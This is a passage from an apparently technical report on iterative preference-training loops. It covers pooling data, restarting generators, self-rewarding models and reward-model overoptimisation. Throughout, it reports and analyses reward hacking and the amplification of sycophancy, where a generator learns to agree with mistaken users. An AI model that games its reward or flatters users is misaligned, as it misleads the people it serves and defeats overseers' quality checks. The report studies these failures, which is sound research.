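After collecting ratings, the developer has to decide what to carry over from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues tested these decisions in a small simulated loop. The generator had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied all the preferences. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts and then trained the generator with PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for almost every setting.

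The experiments used a very low KL penalty, with β at 0.0001. In the ideal solution to the training objective, a score gap of 0.001 would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by e^10, or about 22,000. PPO does not reach that solution in 6,000 steps, but the penalty still did little to stop overoptimisation, which made the differences between designs easy to see.

The first experiment compared three ways of building the reward model's training set. Pooling uses the preference comparisons from every round, so the fourth reward model learns from 4,000. Using only the latest round gives it 1,000. Sampling also gives it 1,000, but takes them equally from all four rounds. The generator restarted from its original version each time.

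Pooling worked best, especially when the KL divergence from the original generator was between 50 and 200. At higher values, gold scores fell below zero for generators trained for a single round, but stayed positive after four rounds with all three methods. These divergences are extreme. The answers were at most 256 word pieces long, so at a KL divergence of 200, the trained generator made each piece of its answers, on average, more than twice as probable as the original did.

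The benefit of pooling seems to come mainly from the amount of data. Sampling gave the reward model as much training data as using only the latest round, and was only slightly better. That comparison is less certain than the others because the latest-round setting had only four seeds. If the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's simulations also applied here, pooling would have reached it in the second round, and the other two methods would never have reached it. A developer with 100,000 comparisons per round might gain much less by keeping those from earlier rounds.

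Experience at Meta also supports keeping earlier batches in the training data. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that the reward model did not forget them as the developers added new ones. The developers attribute this to keeping their rating guidelines almost unchanged.

In each of Llama 3's six rounds, the reward model was trained on all the preference data collected so far, while DPO used only the latest batches. This makes sense because a reward model has to score many kinds of output, and old comparisons give it wider coverage. DPO changes the generator's own probabilities, and there is less to gain from adjusting those for answers the generator has almost stopped giving.

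### Combining reward models

A developer could also keep the old reward models and combine them with the newest one. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, averaging their parameters to make a single model, and taking the lowest score any of them gave, which they call worst-case optimisation. They trained each reward model on a different round's outputs, whereas the usual practice is to train several on the same data.

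Suppose answer C became common only in the fourth round. Three older reward models still score it 1.9, but the newest, trained on ratings that reject it, scores it −0.5. All four score answer A at 1.2. Training on the average score would still favour C, which averages 1.3. Worst-case optimisation would favour A, because it uses C's lowest score, −0.5. However, it can also hold back an excellent new kind of answer if a single outdated reward model scores that answer low.

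With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores did no better than using the latest model alone, and averaging the parameters gave similar results. None of these combinations matched pooling the data. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores and worst-case optimisation both improved greatly and came close to pooling the data by the fourth round.

Pooling is also simpler to run. It makes training the reward model slower each round, but each of the generator's answers then needs only one score. Averaging scores or taking the lowest one requires every old reward model to score every answer throughout training. Averaging parameters avoids this extra scoring.

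### Restart the generator or continue?

The last decision is where the generator starts each round. It can restart from the original version, continue from the latest one, or start somewhere between. For the third option, Wolf and colleagues interpolate between parameters:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × latest generator

When η is 1, this is the same as continuing. A smaller η keeps only part of what the generator learned in the last round.

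The loop keeps what it has learned when the generator is restarted, because the old comparisons stay in the reward model's training data. The latest generator also writes the next round's outputs before the developer sets it aside. If it has learned to give answer C, those outputs can supply the comparisons that train the reward model to reject C, and the next generator starts without the tendency to give C.

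Restarting with pooled data was the most robust combination. Generators that continued from the latest version often could not recover from overoptimisation. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then their outputs had also become less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to reinforce. Interpolation improved steadily, but it did not catch up with restarting and could not rescue the runs that had overoptimised badly. It did much better with the larger reward model.

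Continuing also changes what the KL penalty constrains. With interpolation, the team measured each round's divergence from that round's starting point, so a generator could stay fairly close to its start in every round and still end up far from the original. Restarting prevents this build-up, but all the improvement then has to fit into one round of training, which may limit how good the final generator can become.

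The continuing generators were also at a disadvantage because their reward models learned from the equal sample of 1,000 comparisons. It is therefore fairest to judge them against generators that restarted and used the same sample, and those generators improved every round. It is less clear how well continuing would work with pooled data.

Continuing to train the same generator can work better than restarting it. Asghari and colleagues' best generator never restarted, and it did better than one that restarted every 400 batches (25,600 choices) and retrained on all the data so far. Its reward model learned from 64 new choices before each update, so the generator had little time to exploit an error before raters saw the result.

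Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. The team prevented this by adding a small constant, ε, to the training signal. If the reward model predicts that raters will prefer an answer with probability p, the usual signal is p − 1/2, and the team's signal is p − 1/2 + ε. For example, if p is 0.69 and ε is 0.02, training pushes the better answer up by 0.21 instead of 0.19, and the worse one down by 0.17 instead of 0.19. Training therefore encourages the generator's own answers slightly more than it discourages them. With this change, the generator kept improving without a lower learning rate.

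### How many rounds are worth running?

With pooling and restarting, the reward model's scores moved closer to the gold scores each round. The gains shrank after about three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every design. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two sets of scores, because averages can hide large errors on a few high-scoring answers. In every round, the distributions moved apart again once the generator was far enough from the data.

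In theory, the loop would settle if it reached a reward model that stayed the same after the generator trained on it and raters judged the new outputs. Mathematicians have proved that repeated retraining converges quickly to such a point if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Wolf and colleagues point out that preference loops generally break this condition. A minor correction to the reward model can produce a very different generator. For example, when β is 0.1, changing the reward gap between two equally common answers from −0.1 to 0.1 raises the first answer's share from 27% to 73%.

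These experiments support pooling and restarting as a cautious default for a small project, but are weak evidence about large ones. Both the generator and the reward models were tiny by current standards, and four rounds produced only 4,000 comparisons. The simulated rater had the same preferences in every round. It also judged the final quality, so the experiments could not show what happens when raters prefer something bad. The flattening after three rounds may partly reflect the limits of small models, and is no reason to stop a larger loop that is still improving.

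### Batch size and labelling contracts

Some selection methods work better with small batches, because the developer can update the reward model before choosing the next pairs. If the developer chooses 5,000 pairs at once, hundreds of them may address the same uncertainty in the model. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), a study of active reward modelling, found that the methods it proposed performed better and were generally more stable with small batches, but found no clear trend for the other methods it tested.

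Collecting human labels in a few large batches can bring much of the benefit of using many small ones. In *RLTHF*, where people check doubtful machine labels, spreading the human labels over several rounds improved results by up to 4.2% compared with collecting them all at once. Smaller batches brought no significant further gain, and the paper recommends two batches or a similarly small number. However, its outputs came from a fixed dataset, so later batches helped only because the labels to check were chosen better. When the generator is changing, later batches also cover new outputs, which is a reason to use more of them.

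The number of labels each round gets also matters. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) notes that earlier work on iterative DPO divided labels evenly between rounds, and raises the question of whether early or late rounds should get more. A reward model with almost no data has the most to gain from each additional label, which favours the early rounds. But later generators' outputs are closer to those the final reward model will score, and by then the raters have had more practice.

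Paid raters rarely label data in batches of 64. Under the six-week contracts that Lambert describes, labels arrive weekly, and the team hopes they will be improving its model by week four or five. Suppliers may need to schedule specialists in mathematics or coding weeks ahead, so a developer can't always postpone the work if the generator isn't ready. Lambert warns that data often goes stale if a team can't feed it straight into its training system.

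The time needed for retraining and testing limits how much feedback a weekly schedule allows. If a team needs one week to retrain and test its models after each delivery, the labels from week one can first affect the outputs that people rate in week three. Labels from the last two weeks then arrive too late to change anything raters see before the contract ends. A team that expects to need several rounds should therefore have its training and tests working before the first delivery, or negotiate breaks between batches.

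The *Survey* notes that it may be impractical to keep users of a live product waiting while a system chooses which comparison to show them. A developer can still generate many candidates in advance for paid raters and use a quicker method for live users.

### When old preferences go out of date

Pooling old and new comparisons assumes that people would still make the same choices. This is a separate issue from distribution shift, because a comparison between two answers stays valid after the generator stops producing either of them. It goes out of date only if people's preferences change or the developer changes the instructions.

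*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024), a paper on preferences that change over time, points out that standard RLHF and DPO assume a fixed reward. When preferences change, the conflicting labels look like random noise. Suppose raters chose detailed answers over short ones 80% of the time in four batches, then only 30% of the time in the next two. A reward model trained on all six batches, weighted equally, will predict that raters choose detailed answers about 63% of the time, although most raters now prefer short ones.

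A developer can correct for this by giving old comparisons less weight in the training loss. For example, a batch that is t batches old can have a weight of γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1, so the newest batch has a weight of 1. With γ at 0.5, the estimate in this example falls from 63% to 42%, which at least puts short answers ahead. Keeping only the latest few thousand comparisons, as Dwaracherla and colleagues did, is a cruder way to do this.

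Discounting discards information even when nothing has changed. With γ at 0.5, all the batches a developer ever collects together weigh less than two new ones. In the small-data conditions that Wolf and colleagues studied, that could remove most of the benefit of pooling.

It is therefore worth checking for a change before discounting any comparisons. The developer can show current raters a few hundred old pairs and count how often they agree with the old labels. Suppose two raters working at the same time normally agree on 73% of pairs, as they did for InstructGPT, but current raters match the old labels on only 256 of 400 pairs, or 64%. The standard error is about 2.4 points, so the nine-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If the disagreements mostly involve one feature, such as length, the developer can relabel or discount the affected comparisons and keep the rest at full weight.

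## Can the model rate its own outputs instead of people?

Several teams have tried running the loop with the generator rating its own outputs, to avoid the cost and delay of human ratings. Unlike labels from a stronger model, these ratings come from the same parameters as the outputs.

### Judging and producing

Using a model to rate its own outputs relies on it recognising good answers more reliably than it can write them. This may be possible, much as a person can check a proof that they could not have found.

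Suppose a generator answers a question correctly with probability p, and compares two of its own answers. When exactly one of them is correct, it picks that one with probability q. The answer it picks is then correct with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)q

If p is 60% and q is 80%, the chosen answers are correct 74% of the time, so training towards them should improve the generator. If q is only 50%, the chosen answers are correct 60% of the time, the same as the generator's ordinary answers, and the loop gains nothing however many pairs the model labels. If q is below 50%, the loop makes the generator worse.

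A model tends to make the same mistakes when judging answers as when writing them. If it has learned that boiling removes lead from water, it will recommend boiling and then prefer answers that recommend it. Self-rating is more likely to help with occasional errors, such as an arithmetic mistake that the model makes in one attempt out of five.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks the signals that such loops use by reliability. Formal proof checkers are the most reliable, followed by running code against tests, then judgments from a trained or prompted model, and finally a model's confidence in its own answer. The survey finds that loops with more reliable signals tend to improve more, though it describes this as a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

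### Self-rewarding training

The best-known version comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). The team fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset. They also trained it to judge answers, using 1,630 worked evaluations of answers that people had already ranked. A model wrote these evaluations, and the team kept only those whose scores matched the human ranking.

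Each round then had four steps:

1. The model answers each new prompt four times.
2. The same model scores each answer out of 5, with points for qualities such as relevance, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the team averages the scores.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the trained model starts the next round.

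The first round used about 4,000 pairs and the second about 7,000. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. The team also tested the model's judgments against human rankings.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| After the human examples | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| After one self-rewarded round | 15.4% | 80.4% |
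| After two self-rewarded rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The generator clearly improved by this measure. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also chose later models more often over one trained only on the human-written answers. But the average answer became 2.3 times as long over the two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues note that length may have contributed to the higher win rates.

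The judge improved much less. It judged 65.1% of pairs correctly before it trained on the 1,630 worked evaluations, which added 13.6 points. The two self-rewarded rounds added only 3.0 more. The share of prompts on which it reproduced the full human ranking did not change in the second round.

Despite its name, the loop also relied on two outside models. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained on more than a million human comparisons, wrote the new prompts. Claude 2, another company's model, compared successive versions during training so that the team could decide when to stop.

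The gains were uneven across subjects. Win rates did not improve in mathematics or logical reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as weak in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of a solution rather than the whole solution.

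Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off, but did not run enough rounds to see it. Wu and colleagues offered an explanation in a follow-up the same year. As *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, the model's ability to judge responses can fall behind its ability to write them, and training then stalls. To address this, Wu and colleagues also had the model judge its own judgments, and trained it on the results.

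Even a judge that stays equally accurate will add less each round. If the generator in the earlier example reaches 90% accuracy and q is still 80%, choosing between two answers raises accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 14 points before. Most pairs now contain two correct answers, so there are fewer mistakes to find.

### The score inside a DPO-trained model

Asking a model to write down a score is not the only way to get a judgment from it. DPO leaves a score in the generator's probabilities, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used this score to label new pairs. For each answer, it is

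β × ln(probability after DPO / probability before DPO)

If DPO doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B, then with β at 0.1 their scores are about 0.07 and −0.07. A can have the higher score even if the model still gives B more often, because the score measures how much preference training changed each answer's probability.

The team started with two models that other researchers had trained with DPO on the roughly 60,000 pairs in UltraFeedback. In each of two rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the team paired the answers with the highest and lowest implicit scores. The team then ran DPO again on these pairs, optionally mixed with some of the original ones.

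They compared this method with two alternatives, using AlpacaEval 2 win rates adjusted for length:

| Labels used for further training | Zephyr 7B, rounds 1 and 2 | Llama 3 8B, rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| Original pairs again | 13.4%, 5.0% | 20.2%, 21.0% |
| Scores the model writes when asked | 15.4%, 14.1% | 20.3%, 21.8% |
| Implicit scores | 19.0%, 20.7% | 25.1%, 27.6% |

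Chen and colleagues suspect that written scores from 0 to 5 are too coarse to separate answers that are all fairly good. But their comparison is somewhat unfair to written scores because, unlike Yuan and colleagues, they did not train the models to judge. They also chose some training settings for each method using results on AlpacaEval 2 itself, so all the win rates are probably a little too high.

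The implicit score needed a correction for length. Without one, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. A small penalty per character cut the difference to 21 characters. In the first round for Zephyr, without any original pairs, this penalty raised the win rate from 13.3% to 18.9%, but doubling the penalty brought the win rate down to 14.4%.

On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers, the implicit score agreed with GPT-4o's choice 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data and 65.6% for a public one trained on 555,000 pairs. So a DPO-trained generator may rate its own answers more accurately than a reward model trained on far more data, at least when another language model's choices are the standard.

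The method applies the preferences already in UltraFeedback to answers that were not in the dataset, and adds no new preferences. Dong and colleagues' experiment with a fixed reward model worked the same way. In both cases, the gain depends on how well the old preferences fit the new answers. Chen and colleagues warn that training can collapse if the first DPO stage goes badly, and they saw no steady improvement beyond three rounds.

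### Keeping only confident labels

A reward model can also label data for itself. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15% of the human labels in a preference dataset, then had them label the remaining pairs. A pair entered the next training set only if the reward model gave one answer more than a 55% chance of being good and the other less than 45%. The reward model then trained on these pairs and labelled the data again.

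When too few pairs met this rule, the team switched to pairs whose two probabilities differed by more than 0.3, and they stopped training when too few pairs met that rule as well. On the HH-RLHF conversations, "too few" meant fewer than about 600 predictions.

Across three language models and four datasets, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points and ended 0.3 points below that of reward models trained on all the human labels. With Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF, it rose from 56.9% to 68.6%, compared with 70.5% when trained on all the labels. Gains were much smaller on Stack Overflow data, averaging 2.4 points, because the first 15% of labels had already brought the reward models close to their final accuracy.

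A reward model can learn from its own labels, even though they contain no new preferences, because the unlabelled pairs show which features tend to occur together. If the model has learned that answers citing a source usually win, and those answers also tend to be specific, retraining can teach it to favour specific answers that cite nothing. The same process can also spread a preference for long answers.

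Most of this benefit comes early. The first self-labelled round added an average of 4.5 points, while the second helped least and even lowered accuracy for one model on UltraFeedback. Huang and colleagues found that adding more pairs of the same clear-cut kind soon stopped helping. Their training loss is zero for any pair that the reward model already separates by more than a set margin, so these pairs have no effect. Accuracy rose again in the third round, when the team switched to harder pairs.

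Huang and colleagues also give a proof that accuracy improves or holds steady. It assumes that the first reward model is right more than half the time, and that its confident labels remain right more than half the time in every round. The second assumption is too weak to rule out a decline, because a reward model with 70% accuracy could get worse by training on confident labels that are only 55% accurate. They acknowledge that a rigorous analysis is still needed.

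The experiment also left out the hardest part of a flywheel, where the reward model has to label answers from a generator that was trained against it. All the answers came from existing datasets, and the team trained generators only after the reward model was finished, because training them repeatedly would have cost too much.

### What the 2026 theorem proves

A loop may be able to recover from a poor start. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that under certain conditions the starting model's influence fades over successive rounds. Unlike the rewards described above, their reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it, so the most probable answer always scores highest.

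Each round trains the model to maximise this reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous round's model. The ideal solution to the objective from the start of this report raises the odds between any two answers to the power 1 + 1/β, which squares them when β is 1. Suppose that 60% of the time the model says boiling does not remove lead, and 40% of the time it says boiling does. With β at 1, the odds of 1.5 to 1 become 2.25, then 5.1, then 25.6, so after three rounds the model gives the correct answer 96% of the time. If it had started by giving the wrong answer 60% of the time, it would now give the wrong answer 96% of the time.

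Fu and colleagues measure the quality of the starting model by its confidence. They take the probability of the model's top answer to each prompt, divide 1 by it, and average the results over prompts to get a number called κ₀. A model that gives every top answer a probability of 2% has a κ₀ of 50. They prove that when κ₀ is large compared with the number of examples, for some problems no method of this kind can reliably give the top answer a probability above one half in a single round.

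For several rounds, they prove an upper limit on how often the model stays unsure. After T rounds with n examples each, the share of prompts on which the top answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is, with high probability, at most about

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

This leaves out constants and logarithms. The number c is the lowest probability that any version of the model gives to its top answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and the runner-up. The proof assumes that c and γ are positive, β is at most about 1/√n, and the model is flexible enough to represent the ideal solution.

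Only the last term contains κ₀, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With 10,000 examples per round and c = 0.01, each further round divides it by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues think this is why self-rewarding can overcome a poor start.

The definitions make this result weaker than it sounds. Since c covers every version of the model, including the first, κ₀ can't be greater than 1/c. The term that shrinks with extra rounds is therefore never larger than the term that remains, 1/√c, so for a given c, extra rounds can at most halve the limit. A starting model that is very unsure about some prompts also makes c small, and extra rounds don't remove that effect.

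Long answers make c extremely small. If a model never gives any next word a probability above 90%, its most likely 200-word answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. The limit is then uninformative unless each round has billions of examples, so the theorem is more relevant to short answers.

The larger omission is that the reward includes neither human preferences nor correct answers. The theorem covers only how sure the model becomes of its own top answer, not whether that answer is correct. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to fit an outside preference, but they defend their definition by citing recent work in which this kind of reward did better than trained reward models on reasoning tasks.

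A model can improve by rating its own outputs when its most common answer is usually right. For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions with two choices each. It is right 60% of the time on 80 of them and 40% of the time on the other 20, so its overall accuracy is 56%. Repeated rounds of training on its own ratings push the model towards its more common answer to each question. Accuracy rises to 80% and stays there, because the model now gets the other 20 questions wrong almost every time. The original model could have reached the same 80% by answering each question many times and taking a majority vote.

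This would explain both fast early gains and a plateau. It also fits another team's finding, which Chen, Wang and Qu cite, that confidence-based rewards give too much credit to a model's most confident mistakes.

### Can a model start its own judge?

The theorem can't show whether a model will become a good judge without outside preferences, but Lu and colleagues tested this directly. They trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to answer prompts and to score answers, using up to three kinds of data:

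- **Preference data.** The model scores several answers that already have a known ranking. Its reward runs from 1, if its scores put them in the same order, to −1 if they put them in the reverse order.
- **Checkable problems.** The model solves mathematics and programming problems, and a program checks its solutions.
- **Open-ended instructions.** The model writes eight answers to each prompt, then scores them all, and these scores become the rewards.

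The full method leaves out the open-ended instructions for the first 100 training steps, so that the model learns to judge before its own scores affect its training. The team then varied the mixture of data and tested the resulting judges on RewardBench:

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Checkable problems and self-scored instructions | 62.4 |
| Preference data and self-scored instructions | 84.7 |
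| Preference data and checkable problems | 85.2 |
| Preference data only, as a separate reward model | 83.6 |

Without preference data, the judge scored only about five points higher than the untrained model. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's own rewards are not enough to start a reliable judge, at least when the model has had no earlier instruction training. The judge that scored 85.2 was trained on a mixture without any self-scored answers, so self-scoring can't explain its performance.

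Self-scoring seemed useful once the model had learned to judge. With all three kinds of data, the generator scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.2 for one trained against a separate, fixed reward model. However, the self-scoring model also trained directly on the preference data, which may explain some of the difference.

The starting model also has to be good enough at the task. When the team applied reinforcement learning directly to Llama 3.1 8B, performance collapsed. They had to switch to a version that other researchers had trained further on high-quality reasoning data.

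*CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared self-made data with data from other models for computer-use agents, which operate software through the screen and typed commands. An annotator model turns instructional videos into practice tasks, builds checks for them and diagnoses failed attempts. The agent trains on the successful attempts, and its remaining weaknesses guide the next round of data collection.

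Yu and colleagues found that stronger annotators consistently led to larger gains over successive rounds. The agent still improved when each round's version was the annotator for the next, but by relatively little. The annotator doesn't compare pairs of outputs, so this is only indirect evidence about preference labels. But the tasks come from real videos and have checks that run in real software, and a chatbot rating its own answers has neither. If self-annotation brought only limited gains with that help, there is little reason to expect more from self-rating alone.

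### What has to come from outside

A self-rating loop first needs outside preferences to train its judge. These can come from another model instead of people, as in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the scores, but they must contain information the generator lacks. The loop can then apply these preferences to many new outputs, which seems to produce most of the early gains.

To keep improving after that, the loop needs new information, and the right source depends on the task. For programming and mathematics, it can come from tests and proof checkers. For the tap water question, it could come from a reliable reference on lead or a rater who knows the subject. For jokes and pictures, people's choices are hard to replace.

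Chen, Wang and Qu say it is still unknown how much outside information is enough. They describe an experiment in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work ten times without outside feedback. The amount of change per revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. A single outside check at the third revision got them making progress again. The experiment involved no training, so it only suggests that occasional outside checks may be better than none.

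Those checks should include some labels that the model is confident about. Sending people only the pairs the model is unsure about, as in *RLTHF*, saves money but will miss labels that are confident and wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that a judge and a generator that adapt to each other can end up with the same blind spots, and here one model does both jobs. A developer can send people a random sample of the self-labelled pairs each round and count how often they disagree with the model's labels.

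## How can the loop amplify the errors of a weak reward model?

An error in a reward model can grow in two ways. Within a round, training increases the share of outputs that the reward model overrates. From one round to the next, those outputs displace others, so people have fewer alternatives to choose between. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking (getting high scores without doing what the developers wanted) makes a similar distinction between the pressure of training and the way a generator and its judge adapt to each other. Researchers have measured the growth within a round more thoroughly because it needs only one round and a fixed reward model.

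### Overoptimisation within a round

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. Its scores determined which answer in each of 100,000 pairs was labelled as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each smaller model and tracked how the gold model scored the generator's answers.

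The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score went on rising. To measure how far the generator had moved, the team used d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting point. Two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d(α − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − b × ln d)

Here α is how fast quality improves at first, and b is how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. By the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If α is 1 and b is 0.25, with gains measured in standard deviations of the gold score, the largest gain is one standard deviation. It occurs at a KL divergence of 4, which means choosing from about 150 outputs. The system would lose the whole gain if it chose from about 24 million. The team settled on this formula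 using results with up to 1,000 outputs, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because training can continue. It also uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the generator and to overoptimise it, so a KL limit that suits one method won't suit the other.

Larger reward models withstood more optimization. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed as the reward model grew, but b fell steadily. Small changes in b have a large effect because the formula peaks at d = e^(α/b − 1). With α at 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 20 and raises the largest gain from 1.4 to 1.8. The generator's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter generator started with better answers and gained less than the smaller one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

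More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Going through the same comparisons four times didn't improve the reward models, but using four times as many comparisons clearly did, so they lacked data, not training time. The threshold of about 2,000 comparisons mentioned earlier held for reward models of every size, though Gao and colleagues were less sure of this finding because other results inside OpenAI contradicted it.

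Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When the team added one, it worked like stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the generator had moved, and the penalty only made the generator stop moving sooner. The team warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

Random errors alone can't explain why quality falls, because a higher score still means higher quality on average, as in the earlier best-of-16 example. Quality falls only if the relation between score and quality changes as the generator moves away from the rated data. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

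Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

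### How far a given number of comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified setting, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain in quality can be at most

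σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2fM))

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and f is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the larger of the two, moving the generator further can't raise this ceiling, and with an imperfect reward model it may do harm.

The useful KL divergence grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons, so doubling that number adds about 0.7. If f is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by 37%.

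The team tested the rule over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score closely followed the square root of the logarithm, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. One smooth curve described the results from 600 comparisons upwards, so the threshold of 2,000 may be specific to Gao and colleagues' setup.

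The proof assumes that the developer picks the pairs without knowing anything about their quality. Later rounds break this assumption, because a better generator produces the outputs that people compare. Gao and colleagues roughly estimated that if α and b stayed the same in each round, dividing the distance d into k rounds would increase the gain by b × d × ln k. With α at 1, b at 0.5 and d at 4, one round would gain 1.2 and four rounds would gain 4.

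This estimate is too optimistic because the gains in Wolf and colleagues' experiments shrank after about three rounds for most methods. It also assumes that each new reward model is as reliable on the new outputs as the first was on the old ones, so it leaves out errors that carry over from one round to the next.

### Which features grow

A gold score averages over everything in an output. To find out which errors grow, it helps to follow one feature, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact condition for the ideal solution to the KL-penalised objective. That solution gives each output a weight of e^(score/β). If a share p of the original outputs has the feature, training changes the share by

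p(1 − p) × (average weight with the feature − average weight without it) / average weight of all outputs

The feature therefore spreads exactly when outputs with it carry a higher average weight than outputs without it. If the generator almost never agrees with mistaken users, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so the loop can amplify this behavior only slightly unless the weights are very unequal.

Average scores can hide the problem. Suppose a fifth of the answers agree with a mistaken user. Nine in ten of these score 0, and the rest, which are warm and well written, score 2. Every answer that corrects the user scores 0.5, so corrections score higher on average, 0.5 to 0.2. Light training, with β at 2, lowers the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 19%. With β at 0.5, training raises the share to 37%, because it makes the few high-scoring answers much more common. A developer who checked only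 the average scores, or trained only lightly, would miss this.

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of this kind of agreement, called sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to raters who favour answers that share the user's view. On benchmark prompts, they found that reward models often scored agreeing with the user above correcting them, and that the difference in scores predicted whether the generator would come to agree more or less.

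Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that training can amplify a feature raters do not want if it tends to accompany quality, and that the amplification stopped when the two were no longer correlated.

### How a small bias builds up over rounds

A toy model shows what happens when the loop repeats this selection. Suppose a share p of outputs has a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as opening with a compliment. A selector, which can be a rater or a reward model, sees two random outputs and keeps one. The next generator learns to imitate the outputs that the selector kept. If both outputs have the feature, the one it keeps does too. If only one has it, the selector picks that one in a fraction a of cases. The new share is then

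p² + 2p(1 − p)a

Starting from 20%, the share of outputs with the feature changes as follows:

| Rounds | a = 0.4 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 20% | 23% |
| 5 | 8% | 20% | 39% |
| 10 | 3% | 20% | 64% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 20% | 94% |

In the right-hand column, a selector that slightly favours compliments almost doubles their share in five rounds. No round changes the share by more than five percentage points, so a developer who compares each generator only with the previous one could easily miss the trend.

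When a is 0.5, the share stays where it is. If a biased selector has raised it to 39% and the developer then switches to raters who don't care about compliments, it stays at 39%. If the new raters dislike compliments as mildly as the old ones liked them (a = 0.4), the share takes five rounds to fall back below 20%. Restarting from the original generator returns it to 20% at once, which may partly explain why restarting worked well for Wolf and colleagues.

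A feature that has spread widely is also harder to study, because a reward model can learn whether the feature matters only from pairs in which one output has it and the other doesn't. If 20% of outputs have the feature, about 320 of 1,000 random pairs are of this kind. If 94% have it, only about 110 are.

The formula is the simplest case of a model in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024), which studies generators trained on outputs that users picked, such as the Midjourney images in the public JourneyDB dataset. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if a generator trains only on such outputs and copies them perfectly, the average reward rises every round, faster when the outputs vary more in reward, until only the outputs with the highest reward remain. "Reward" here means whatever the selector prefers,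 so the proof applies whether the selector favors correct answers or flattering ones.

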